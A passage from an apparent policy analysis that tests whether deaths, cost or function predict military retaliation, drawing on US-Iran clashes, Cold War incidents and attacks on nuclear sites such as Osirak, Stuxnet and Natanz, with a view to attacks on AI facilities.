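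Leaders sometimes consider the financial loss from an attack. According to Esper, Trump did so at first after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone. If Iran had destroyed something worth $10 billion, Trump might have found it harder to shift his focus from money to lives.

### Thresholds set by function

An asset can also matter because of what it does, regardless of its cost. A country that lost its missile-warning satellites, which have no crew, might be unable to tell whether a nuclear attack had begun. Its leaders would have reason to respond forcefully because of what might come next. This motive is closer to Lin-Greenberg's instrumental mechanism than to anger over deaths.

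American nuclear policy leaves room for a threshold of this kind. The Defense Department's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* limited the possible use of nuclear weapons to "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Obama administration's 2010 review had not included such attacks, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* points out. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued under the Biden administration, also allowed for using nuclear weapons first in response to such attacks and warned that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons capable of them.

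The policy was still in force in August 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had told senators in March that he did not plan a new formal posture review. He and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, then reaffirmed the existing policy while discussing a less formal review of nuclear strategy, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

The key word in these statements is "strategic", which does not depend on a death toll. An attack might be strategic because it killed thousands of people, but so might one that blinded the country's missile-warning satellites and killed nobody. Russia's military doctrine takes a similar view of damage to most of its space-based assets. Analysts cited in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* worry especially about a state that discovers, during a crisis, that a rival has broken into its nuclear command and communications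 networks. The intruder may have damaged nothing and may only be spying, but the victim could fear that it was about to lose the ability to fire back, and might strike while it still could.

The value of an asset's function can differ greatly from its price. An ageing radar that covers the only gap in a warning system may be more dangerous to attack than an expensive new dam. The public may not make this distinction. Leal and Musgrave's respondents cared more that an attack had happened than whether it hit a business, a hospital or the military. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how a president would react to losing a warning satellite, because advisers would explain exactly what the country could no longer detect.

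Declared policy is also an imperfect guide. The 2018 review set out to "retain some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response, a phrase that Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes with approval. Ambiguity makes it harder for an attacker to work out how much damage it can safely do, but it also leaves the president free to do nothing. Kreps and Schneider doubted that threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack would deter anyone, because their research suggested that Americans would consider such a response excessive and adversaries would know it. A threat to bomb the base an attack came from would be easier to believe.

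These policies show that the US government has not publicly accepted the strong version of the casualty threshold. They don't refute it, because it concerns what states do rather than what they threaten. But if the US would consider using nuclear weapons after some attacks without making deaths a condition, an adversary cannot safely assume that it would rule out an air strike just because nobody had died.

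## Do deaths predict when states strike back?

American presidents have ordered air strikes after attacks that killed nobody, and have held back after attacks that killed dozens. The strikes after non-fatal attacks contradict the strong version of the casualty threshold, in which states use force only after deaths, but the weak version, in which deaths only make force more likely, could still be true. In the cases below, a response counts as forceful only if it hits whoever carried out the attack.

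The United States and Iran are a good first case because they have been opponents for more than four decades, and Iran and the militias it backs have carried out both fatal and non-fatal attacks on Americans.

### One American death

In the week that Iran shot down the Global Hawk, *Pompeo Warns Iran About Trigger for U.S. Military Action* (Ryan, Jaffe and Hudson, 2019) reported that the secretary of state had privately warned Iran's leaders that the United States would counterattack if Iran or one of its proxies killed even one American service member. Some of Trump's officials thought the policy was too aggressive.

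The warning that a death would bring force did not rule out force if nobody died, as Trump showed that same week when he came close to launching a strike over the drone.

That June, Trump also authorised the killing of General Qassem Soleimani if Iranian aggression led to an American's death, according to five current and former officials cited by MSNBC. He kept the final decision on any specific operation.

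That autumn, militias backed by Iran fired rockets about ten times at Iraqi bases that housed American troops. The attacks killed no Americans, and the United States did not strike back. On 27 December the militias fired about 30 rockets at a base near Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and wounding four service members. Two days later American aircraft bombed Kataib Hezbollah, the militia the United States blamed, and killed 25 fighters, according to the Californian television station KERO. A crowd of militia supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Soleimani.

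These rocket attacks test the effect of deaths more fairly than most historical cases, because the attackers used similar weapons against similar bases, and unguided rockets are so inaccurate that luck largely decides whether anyone dies. The United States struck only after the attack that killed an American, but that attack was also unusually large. General Mark Milley, the country's senior military officer, argued that nobody fires 31 rockets as a warning shot. Washington may therefore have been responding to the attack's size as well as the death.

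The contractor's death is less clearly the reason for killing Soleimani. Officials said they killed him to stop attacks he was planning, though MSNBC pointed out that Trump's authorisation of the killing months earlier could undermine that explanation. The attack on the embassy, which killed no Americans, had also raised tensions.

### Al Asad and Tower 22

On 8 January, Iran answered Soleimani's death by firing more than a dozen ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases with American troops, most of them at Al Asad in western Iraq. The missiles killed nobody. Trump announced that morning that all American soldiers were safe and that Iran seemed to be standing down. He promised more sanctions, but the United States did not strike back.

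Over the following weeks, doctors diagnosed traumatic brain injuries in more than 100 of the soldiers. Trump dismissed the early cases as headaches. The Pentagon first reported injuries about a week after the attack, when the two governments had already de-escalated. Officials know about deaths within hours, but this kind of injury can take days to diagnose, so it may have little influence on a quick decision.

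Preparation did much to prevent deaths. American intelligence had seen signs of the attack, and commanders had moved many people and aircraft off the base. Iran had also warned Iraq's prime minister shortly beforehand. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later estimated that the United States might otherwise have lost 100 to 150 people. Milley said at the time that he thought the Iranians had meant to kill. If he was right, the United States held back because of the attack's outcome rather than Iran's intent.

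Trump had another reason to stop, since he had just killed one of Iran's most important generals. Iran fired the missiles in reply, so both sides could claim to have had the last word. It is hard to know whether he would have been as forgiving if the attack had been unprovoked. When rockets killed two American soldiers and a British one at Camp Taji in Iraq that March, the United States bombed militia weapons stores the next day.

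The record under Joe Biden fits the strong version much less well. From October 2023, after the war in Gaza began, Iranian-backed militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times in about three months. None of these attacks directly killed an American, though a contractor died of a heart problem while sheltering during a false alarm. Biden still ordered several rounds of air strikes, usually on one to three sites at a time. One round followed a drone attack on Christmas Day that critically injured a soldier.

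On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Five days later American aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, and the following week a drone killed a Kataib Hezbollah commander in Baghdad.

Biden had already used force before the deaths at Tower 22, so they didn't decide whether he would. They probably did make him use much more of it, although he was also responding to months of attacks that smaller strikes had failed to stop. He still did not bomb Iran itself.

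### Drones lost in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in early April. Iran destroyed many American drones during the year. A US official put MQ-9 Reaper losses at about 30 by early July (ABC News, *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says*, 2026). The Washington Post reported at least 45 lost by August, roughly a quarter of the fleet (cited in Abushamala, *Iran says it downed US-made MQ-9 drone over southern Hormozgan province*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office counted at least 24 in September and valued them at about $720 million (Israel National News, *Iran downed at least two American drones in recent days*).

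Most of these losses can't be used to test a casualty threshold. The United States was already bombing Iran when many of them happened, so it did not retaliate separately for each drone. The losses during the ceasefire are more useful, especially the loss of an MQ-1 at the end of May.

The date needs care because Iran has reported shooting down several drones of this type. According to the Free Press Journal's *US CENTCOM Conducts Self-Defence Strikes On Iranian Drone & Radar Sites*, Iran says the Revolutionary Guards shot the drone down early on Sunday 31 May after it entered Iranian airspace. CENTCOM, the US military's command for the Middle East, said in *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) that the drone had been over international waters and that American aircraft carried out strikes on Saturday and Sunday, 30 and 31 May.

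The two accounts may refer to the same night, because early Sunday in Iran was still Saturday evening at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida. If CENTCOM was using Iranian dates, though, its Saturday strikes probably came before the shootdown and were a response to something else.

CENTCOM announced that it had hit radar and drone-control sites at Goruk and on Qeshm Island "in response to aggressive Iranian actions that included the shootdown". It added that no American service members were harmed. The United States publicly gave the loss of a drone as one reason for bombing Iran, which it had nearly done in 2019.

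There were other reasons to strike too. CENTCOM also said its aircraft had destroyed two attack drones that threatened ships, and a state that has recently fought a war can more easily order a few more strikes. But the drone did not need to be especially valuable to prompt a response. CENTCOM would not say whether it was an old Predator (the model in Lin-Greenberg's wargames) or a newer Gray Eagle. In *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) considered the Gray Eagle more likely. Israel National News valued two Predators at about $8 million, while a single Gray Eagle can be worth tens of millions.

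The exchange soon put people at risk. After the American strikes, Iran said it had fired missiles at American soldiers in Kuwait, and the United States said it had shot the missiles down, according to PBS's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles* (2026). On 2 June the United States struck Qeshm again after attempted attacks on ships and neighbouring countries, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). Three days later it shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz, then hit coastal radar sites. DroneXL (2026) counted this as at least the fourth strike since the truce that the United States had announced as self-defence.

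At the same time, Trump was describing American deaths as a reason to restart the war. US officials said he had told aides he would consider ending the ceasefire if Iran killed American troops, according to Mint's *Trump tells aides he won't resume all-out war with Iran*. When a reporter asked him about this on 4 June, he said killing troops "would be a good reason to do so", according to NDTV Profit's *'If They Killed US Troops..'* (2026).

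Trump was apparently willing to order limited strikes when no Americans had died, but treated deaths as grounds for a much larger response. Deaths may therefore matter more in deciding whether to move from a limited strike to a wider war than in deciding whether to move from a show of force to a limited strike. Biden's response to the Tower 22 attack also suggests this.

However, deaths were only one possible reason to go further. In July, Trump signalled that the ceasefire was over, and the two countries exchanged strikes from 8 to 24 July. CENTCOM justified the American strikes of 8 July by citing Iranian attacks on commercial ships and their crews. In its statement, as quoted by ABC News, it did not mention dead American troops or lost drones.

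The government said much less about some later losses. In September, anonymous officials confirmed that Iran had shot down at least two more MQ-1s, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*, while CENTCOM declined to comment. On 29 October, Iranian media reported another loss, which the US military did not initially confirm (News, *Iran says it has shot down another US drone*, 2026). This silence fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that governments can play down the loss of a machine. It also makes it impossible to tell whether any particular strike that autumn was a response to a lost drone.

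### The frigates Roberts and Stark

The clearest case of the United States using force after a non-fatal attack took place in the Gulf in 1988. Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers. On 14 April the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine, which blew a large hole in its hull and injured ten sailors but killed no one. Divers found other mines nearby, and the United States said their markings matched those on mines it had seized from an Iranian ship the previous year.

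Four days later, in Operation Praying Mantis, the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms. When Iranian ships and boats joined the fight, the Navy sank several of them, including a frigate. More than 50 Iranians died. Two American marines died when their helicopter crashed, so more Americans died in the retaliation than in the mine explosion.

Praying Mantis refutes the strong version, which concerns actual deaths, because the mine had killed no one. The operation was a deliberate attack by one state on another, and American officials said openly that it was a reply to the mine. The mine could easily have killed sailors, however, which is a fair objection to applying the case to uninhabited assets.

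Eleven months before the Roberts hit the mine, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at another American frigate, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The United States did not strike Iraq. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake, and Ronald Reagan accepted the explanation. The United States also favoured Iraq in its war with Iran.

Both frigates were serving in the same waters under the same president, so some of the usual differences between cases don't apply. Reagan used force after the attack that killed no one but not after the one that killed 37, which is the opposite of what a casualty threshold would predict. He seems to have cared more about who attacked and whether they did so deliberately.

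### A plot that failed

In 1993, Bill Clinton used force against Iraq over a reported assassination plot that was never carried out. Kuwaiti authorities said they had uncovered a plan to kill former president George H. W. Bush with a car bomb during his visit to Kuwait in April, and American investigators concluded that Iraq's intelligence service was behind it. On 26 June, American ships fired 23 cruise missiles at the service's headquarters in Baghdad.

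Clinton called the plot an attack on the country and on all Americans. He timed the missiles to arrive in the middle of the night, when fewer people would be in the building, but some missed and hit houses. Iraq said eight civilians died. The planners of this strike and of the cancelled 2019 strike on Iran both tried to limit deaths, but only Trump treated the likely deaths as a reason to call off the strike.

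Bush's visit passed safely and nothing of value was destroyed, so neither casualties nor the cost of the damage can explain Clinton's response. He was punishing an attempt to kill. Yet Trump did not strike after Al Asad, even though Milley thought Iran had also tried to kill Americans. An attempt to kill can be enough for a forceful response, but leaders evidently don't treat such attempts consistently. An attempt on a former president's life also threatens the state's standing in a way that an attack on a few soldiers may not.

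A strike on Iraq also carried little risk in 1993. Iraq had lost a war to an American-led coalition two years earlier and could do little in return.

### Thirty-one dead and no strike

North Korea was a much more dangerous opponent. On 15 April 1969, its fighters shot down an American EC-121, a propeller-driven surveillance plane, over the Sea of Japan. According to the United States, the plane was about 90 nautical miles from the coast, far outside North Korean airspace. All 31 men aboard died.

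Richard Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield but instead sent aircraft carriers into the Sea of Japan and announced that the reconnaissance flights would continue with fighter escorts. The defence secretary and the secretary of state had argued against a strike. American forces were fighting in Vietnam, and North Korea might have responded to an air strike by attacking the South. The carriers also needed several days to arrive, which gave the initial anger time to fade. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later called the administration's handling of the crisis weak and indecisive.

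The deaths of 31 people on a crewed aircraft in international airspace did not lead to a strike, so a single death on another aircraft need not lead to one either. The likely consequences of a strike mattered more than the number of dead, as they did when Russia held back against Turkey in 2015.

For the same reason, it is difficult to learn much from the American drone that went down in the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. Two Russian fighters dumped fuel on the MQ-9 over international waters, and one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video of the encounter and kept flying drones in the area, but did not use force.

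Remote-controlled restraint predicts this mild response, but the United States might well have held back even if the aircraft had carried a crew. Russia has nuclear weapons, and Washington was trying to help Ukraine without fighting Russia directly. Milley also said he was not sure the Russian pilot had meant to make contact.

### Every combination occurs

| | Forceful reply | No forceful reply |
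|---|---|---|
| **Deaths on the attacked side** | Contractor killed in Iraq, 2019; Camp Taji, 2020; Tower 22, 2024 | EC-121, 1969; USS Stark, 1987; Su-24, 2015 (Russia bombed rebels in Syria but not Turkey) |
| **No deaths** | USS Samuel B. Roberts, 1988; plot against Bush, 1993; militia attacks, late 2023; MQ-1 drone, May 2026 | Global Hawk, June 2019; rocket attacks in Iraq, autumn 2019; Al Asad, 2020; Black Sea MQ-9, 2023 |

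The strong version fails, and it would fail even if one threw out the doubtful cases and kept only the Roberts.

In these cases, the risk of striking back seems to predict retaliation at least as well as deaths do. The forceful replies were against militias, a defeated Iraq, and an Iran that was exhausted by war in 1988 and had just lost much of its military in 2026. Restraint is easier to find where the opponent was North Korea, Russia or a member of NATO. This pattern is only suggestive, since it is easy to decide afterward that a country left alone was too dangerous to hit. It also doesn't explain the lack of retaliation for the Stark, because Iraq was not a frightening opponent for the United States in 1987.

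Deaths predict retaliation better when the opponent stays the same. Against the militias in Iraq and Syria, the United States struck back after each of the fatal attacks in the table, and its largest strikes followed the attack that killed three soldiers. This fits the weak version. But all of these responses came from one country, which could bomb the militias at little risk to itself.

### The selection problem

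The examples here are well known partly because they are surprising. Historians remember the EC-121 because Nixon did not retaliate, while an ordinary border shooting followed by shelling attracts little attention. Counting the cases in each box therefore would not show how much deaths raise the chance of a retaliatory strike.

Even a complete list would have a deeper problem, because attackers choose their targets with the likely response in mind. In an invented example, a government attacked during a tense crisis would strike back 90 per cent of the time after deaths and 40 per cent after a non-fatal attack. In a calmer crisis, it would strike back 20 per cent of the time after deaths and 5 per cent after a non-fatal attack. Deaths make retaliation much more likely in both crises.

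Now suppose that attackers can tell tense crises from calm ones, and take care to kill nobody only in the tense ones. A researcher who examined 100 non-fatal and 100 fatal attacks would find 40 strikes after the non-fatal attacks and 20 after the fatal ones. Deaths would appear to make a strike less likely, even though they make it more likely in both kinds of crisis. In the terms of the weak version, the researcher would be comparing P(F | D) with P(F | not D) while X differed between the two groups.

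The bias can also run the other way, making deaths look more important than they are. A government that is ready for war may use heavier weapons and kill more people, and the other side may strike back because it sees that war is coming. Nobody can tell from the table alone which bias is larger.

Iran's behaviour suggests that attackers do make such choices. Brigadier General Hajizadeh claimed that his forces had spared a crewed aircraft in June 2019, and Iran's warning to Iraq before the missiles hit Al Asad gave people time to take cover. If Iran was trying to stay below an American threshold, the threshold helped to make the Al Asad attack non-fatal. In that case, the lack of an American strike shows that Iran judged Trump correctly on that occasion, but it is weaker evidence of how he would have responded to a non-fatal attack by a less careful enemy.

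Lin-Greenberg also responds to the related objection that leaders send drones only where little is at stake, arguing that a state can't fully control the stakes because a rival may raise them after the drones arrive. This is a reasonable answer about drone deployments, but it doesn't address the attacker's choice of what to hit and whom to spare.

One remedy is to look for cases in which deaths depended on luck, as with the rockets in Iraq. Another is to collect every dispute, including those in which little happened. The best-known attempt is the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816. Researchers give each dispute a hostility level from 1 to 5, where 4 is a use of force and 5 is war, and a fatality level from 0, for no deaths, to 6, for a thousand or more. Lin-Greenberg notes that his ranking of responses is consistent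 with the dataset's ordering of actions by intensity.

Disputes with more deaths tend to have higher hostility levels, but partly by definition, because a dispute counts as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. The fatality level also covers the whole dispute, including deaths caused by the retaliation. If one state sinks an empty boat and the other replies with an air strike that kills 50 people, the dataset records a violent dispute with dozens of deaths. A simple correlation would count this case as support for the casualty threshold, but it is evidence against the threshold because the air strike was a reply to an attack that killed no one.

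A companion file breaks disputes since 1993 into separate incidents and records the deaths in each. A researcher could use it to compare what states did after fatal and non-fatal incidents, though attackers' choices would still bias the comparison. The comparison would also leave out the militia rockets of 2019 and the drone that hit Tower 22, because the dataset covers only disputes between states.

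## How did states respond to attacks on their nuclear sites?

A nuclear site resembles an AI facility more closely than a frigate or a drone does. It is a fixed, expensive and technical installation on the state's own soil, and enemies usually attack it to delay a programme rather than to win a battle. Such attacks are rare. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three targeted attacks up to that year: the raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Israel's air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Her count excludes covert sabotage and the bombing of nuclear sites in wider wars.

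| Attack | Deaths | Damage | Did the attacker admit it? | Main replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | 11 | Reactor destroyed before it started up | Yes, about a day later | UN complaint; secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Unknown | Unfinished reactor destroyed | Only in 2018 | Denial; Syria cleared the site |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | None known | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | No | New centrifuges; probably cyberattacks |
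| Natanz, Iran, 2021 | None reported | Power supply and centrifuges | Not officially | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent |
| Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | None reported at the sites | Severe damage at all three | Yes, at once | Missiles fired at an American base |

Only in 2025 did the attacked state openly fire on the attacker, and it was already at war by then.

### Eleven deaths at Osirak

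On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian (Daragahi, 2021, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions*), though a BBC report from the time, reprinted by the Macau Daily Times, mentioned no casualties. Osirak therefore belongs with the cases in which a state lost people and did not strike back.

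Israel tried to limit deaths when it bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor on June 7, 1981. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) explained that the air force chose a Sunday because it expected the 100–150 foreign experts to be away. Most of them had the day off, according to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981). The statement also claimed that no foreign expert had been hurt, but the raid killed Damien Chaussepied, a 25-year-old French engineer. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that France began evacuating most of its staff as soon as it heard the news. Sunday is a working day in Iraq, so the timing protected Europeans more than Iraqis.

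Israel also argued that it had to attack before the reactor was running, because bombing it later would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service thought lethal doses in the city were very unlikely. But if the Israeli cabinet believed the argument, wanting to avoid deaths gave it a reason to attack sooner.

Iraq did not attack Israel in response to the 1981 Israeli raid on its Osirak reactor. It kept quiet about the raid until Israel announced it, then took its case to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned Israel and declared Iraq entitled to redress. Saddam Hussein reportedly had the colonel in charge of air defence in western Iraq executed.

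It would have been hard for Saddam to retaliate against Israel for the 1981 raid on his reactor. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and two months before the Israeli raid, Iranian aircraft had bombed an Iraqi air base called H-3. American intelligence concluded that they had destroyed 27 aircraft. Those hit included several long-range bombers that Iraq might have used against Israel. In 1991, when the war with Iran was over and Iraq had longer-range missiles, Saddam fired about 40 of them at Israeli cities. He was trying to draw Israel into the Gulf War, not avenge the reactor, but the attacks show that he was willing to strike Israel. Iraq's weakness and its war with Iran explain his restraint in 1981 better than the number of deaths does.

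### Retaliation by building faster

Saddam's most serious response to the attack on Osiraq was a secret nuclear weapons programme built up over years, rather than a military strike. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter describes how Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been under arrest since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Saddam said that the goal "from today" was to build a nuclear weapon in secret. The programme eventually grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

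Iraq also became much better at hiding its nuclear work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. While the real work went on elsewhere, inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins. According to Reiter, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise industrial plants and how to build with "blow-away" walls, which leave enough of a structure standing after a bombing for quick repairs.

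Rebuilding a nuclear programme can be a form of retaliation, although a state may simply want back what it lost. The attacker struck to delay the programme, so a larger and better hidden one harms the attacker directly. Saddam himself gave Israel's attack as his reason for wanting the weapon, and JTA reported that he publicly asked "all peace-loving nations" to help the Arabs acquire atomic arms. Rebuilding also lets a weak state respond without having to get aircraft past the enemy's defences.

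It is less certain how much of the growth the raid caused. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Using later Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack and that the attack triggered one. An account published by USC Dornsife similarly describes the earlier effort as exploratory and incoherent. The three accounts differ on what weapons effort Saddam had before June 1981, but all three describe him as wanting the bomb more afterwards. Some of the later expansion probably had other causes, including the war with Iran and, from 1990, the invasion of Kuwait.

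The attack on Osirak may still have achieved its purpose. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter cites and disputes, points out that Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Losing the reactor had forced it to switch from making plutonium in a reactor to enriching uranium, which was harder for Iraq. Reiter answers that Osirak would never have supplied much plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, and a bomb needs at least 5. To make that much secretly, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians.

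Braut-Hegghammer thinks the attack both created a determined weapons programme and pushed it onto a slower technical route. She writes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991, which slightly overstates its progress. By Reiter's account, Iraq had one working centrifuge in August 1990, and Jafar expected enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. A researcher who recorded only what Iraq did in the weeks after the raid would find a diplomatic complaint and miss the effects on the weapons programme.

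### Silence over al-Kibar

Israel destroyed a second reactor on 6 September 2007, at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. Unlike Osirak, it was secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, later concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor. Unconfirmed reports claimed that ten North Korean scientists died there. If so, Syria could not admit that they had been present.

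Syria complained to the United Nations that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but denied that they had hit anything important. President Bashar al-Assad later called the target an unused military building. Syria then cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. Israel said nothing officially until March 2018. In his memoir, George W. Bush recalls that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted secrecy to avoid forcing Assad to retaliate.

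To justify retaliating, Assad would have had to explain what he was avenging. If he had announced that Israel had destroyed a Syrian reactor, he would have admitted breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This gave him a strong reason not to retaliate, and because Israel stayed silent, he could hold back without public humiliation. Syria's forces were also far weaker than Israel's. Given these reasons for restraint, it is impossible to tell whether a large number of Syrian deaths would have changed his mind, though deaths would have been harder to hide than a destroyed building.

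There is no good evidence that Syria tried to rebuild, and from 2011 it was in a civil war. The Belfer Center brief suggests why Syria and Iran differed. A state at an early stage of its nuclear programme may find it too costly to replace what it has lost, while one that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has more reason to build a deterrent. Syria and Iran fit this hypothesis well. Iraq fits less well, because it depended on a foreign reactor in 1981 but still expanded its programme after it was attacked.

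### Two attacks on Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, a model for some proposals to sabotage AI projects, was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010, and outside analysts think Stuxnet had wrecked many of them.

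For months, the Iranians appear to have blamed faulty equipment for the damage Stuxnet caused. Security researchers identified the worm in June 2010, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad did not admit until that November that hostile software had damaged some centrifuges. Iran couldn't retaliate before it knew it had been attacked, so its early inaction isn't evidence for or against a casualty threshold.

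Once Iran knew about Stuxnet, it replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. It also seems to have responded with cyberattacks. A 2016 US indictment charged seven Iranians over a campaign that began in late 2011 and repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. In August 2012 the Shamoon virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. Iran denied involvement, and it had other grievances at the time, above all sanctions on its banks and oil, but Stuxnet was likely part of the reason. If so, Iran retaliated with the same kind of weapon, but against companies that had no part in the original attack.

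The second attack was physical. Just before dawn on 11 April 2021, a few hours after staff had celebrated National Nuclear Day, an explosion struck the power supply for the underground centrifuges at Natanz. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that several hundred people on the night shift had to leave. Nobody was reported killed, but the building was occupied, and whoever ordered the attack accepted some risk to the people inside.

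Iran at first played down the suspected sabotage of its uranium enrichment site at Natanz. According to Janes' *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency described an "accident" without injuries, and later an explosion that had done insignificant damage. The head of the same agency called it "nuclear terrorism". AFP's *Iran nuclear site 'sabotaged'; what about 2015 accord?* (2021) also noted the contradictions. By the next day, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif had accused Israel in a letter to the UN secretary-general, which The Iran Primer published.

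Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent. According to a diplomat cited by the International Crisis Group, it would also replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 more with 50 per cent higher capacity. Inspectors soon confirmed that 60 per cent enrichment had begun at a separate above-ground plant. The Financial Tribune reported that Iran had previously reached 20 per cent and that the 2015 nuclear agreement allowed only 3.67 per cent.

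These percentages give the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. Enriching natural uranium from 0.7 per cent to 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90, because most of the unwanted uranium is removed in the early stages. At 60 per cent, only a few per cent of the work remains. Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent therefore sharply shortened the time it would need to make the material for a bomb.

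Iran's government said it was enriching uranium to 60% to demonstrate its technical capacity after the sabotage, and that it could quickly reverse course if the United States lifted sanctions, according to Reuters' *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show nuclear prowess, is reversible* (2021). Iranian and American officials were then in indirect talks in Vienna about reviving the 2015 agreement, so enrichment served as a bargaining chip as well as a reply to Israel. Iran might eventually have taken this step without the sabotage, but the timing strongly suggests that the sabotage brought it forward.

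Iran may have responded with force as well as enrichment. On 13 April someone attacked an Israeli-operated ship off the coast of the United Arab Emirates, and Israeli media blamed Iran. The two countries had been accusing each other of attacks on ships since March, so this attack could have been part of that exchange rather than retaliation for Natanz. If Iran did attack the ship because of Natanz, it used force in response to an attack that had killed nobody, but it did so covertly and outside Israeli territory.

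### June 2025 and Al Udeid

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan. Iran does not appear to have reported any deaths at the three sites, and an official of its state broadcaster said the country had emptied them beforehand.

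The day after the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Iran said it had fired 14, matching the number of bombs the Americans had used. Qatar said air defences stopped all but one. Nobody died. The United States had already moved most of its aircraft off the base, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving early notice. He did not retaliate, and announced a ceasefire within hours.

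Iran's response to the American strikes in 2025 is a poor test of the strong version of the casualty threshold. Iran answered a non-fatal attack with a limited strike, which would count against the threshold, but the war had already killed hundreds of Iranians, including senior generals and nuclear scientists. Iran had also been firing missiles at Israel for over a week, so its leaders only had to decide whether to use force against the United States as well. They were probably responding to America's entry into the war as much as to the damage at Fordow. Iran might have responded very differently if the United States had bombed the same three empty sites in peacetime.

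The same problem affects Trump's decision not to retaliate for the attack on Al Udeid. No American had died, but he also wanted to end the war, had just destroyed many of his intended targets, and had seen Iran take care not to hurt anyone. The case closely resembles the 2020 missile attack on Al Asad.

In 2019, Trump compared lives with lives and, at first, money with money. In 2025, Iran compared numbers of munitions. It fired 14 missiles, the same number of munitions used in the attack, so it could call its reply equal even though it did only a small fraction of the damage. A government that wants to stop fighting can often find some measure by which the two sides are even.

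After the missile attack, Iran also responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July. The agency's inspectors could then no longer verify where Iran kept its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and they still had not accounted for it when a new war began in February 2026.

### How much did the lack of deaths matter?

Eleven people died in the 1981 attack, so a low death toll can't explain why Iraq held back. The number killed at al-Kibar is unknown, so the explanation can't be tested there. It is more plausible for Iran, which already had missiles that could reach Israel in 2021 but did not fire them in response to the attack on Natanz. Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with about 300 drones and missiles, after an air strike on its consulate compound in Damascus killed seven members of the Revolutionary Guards, including two generals.

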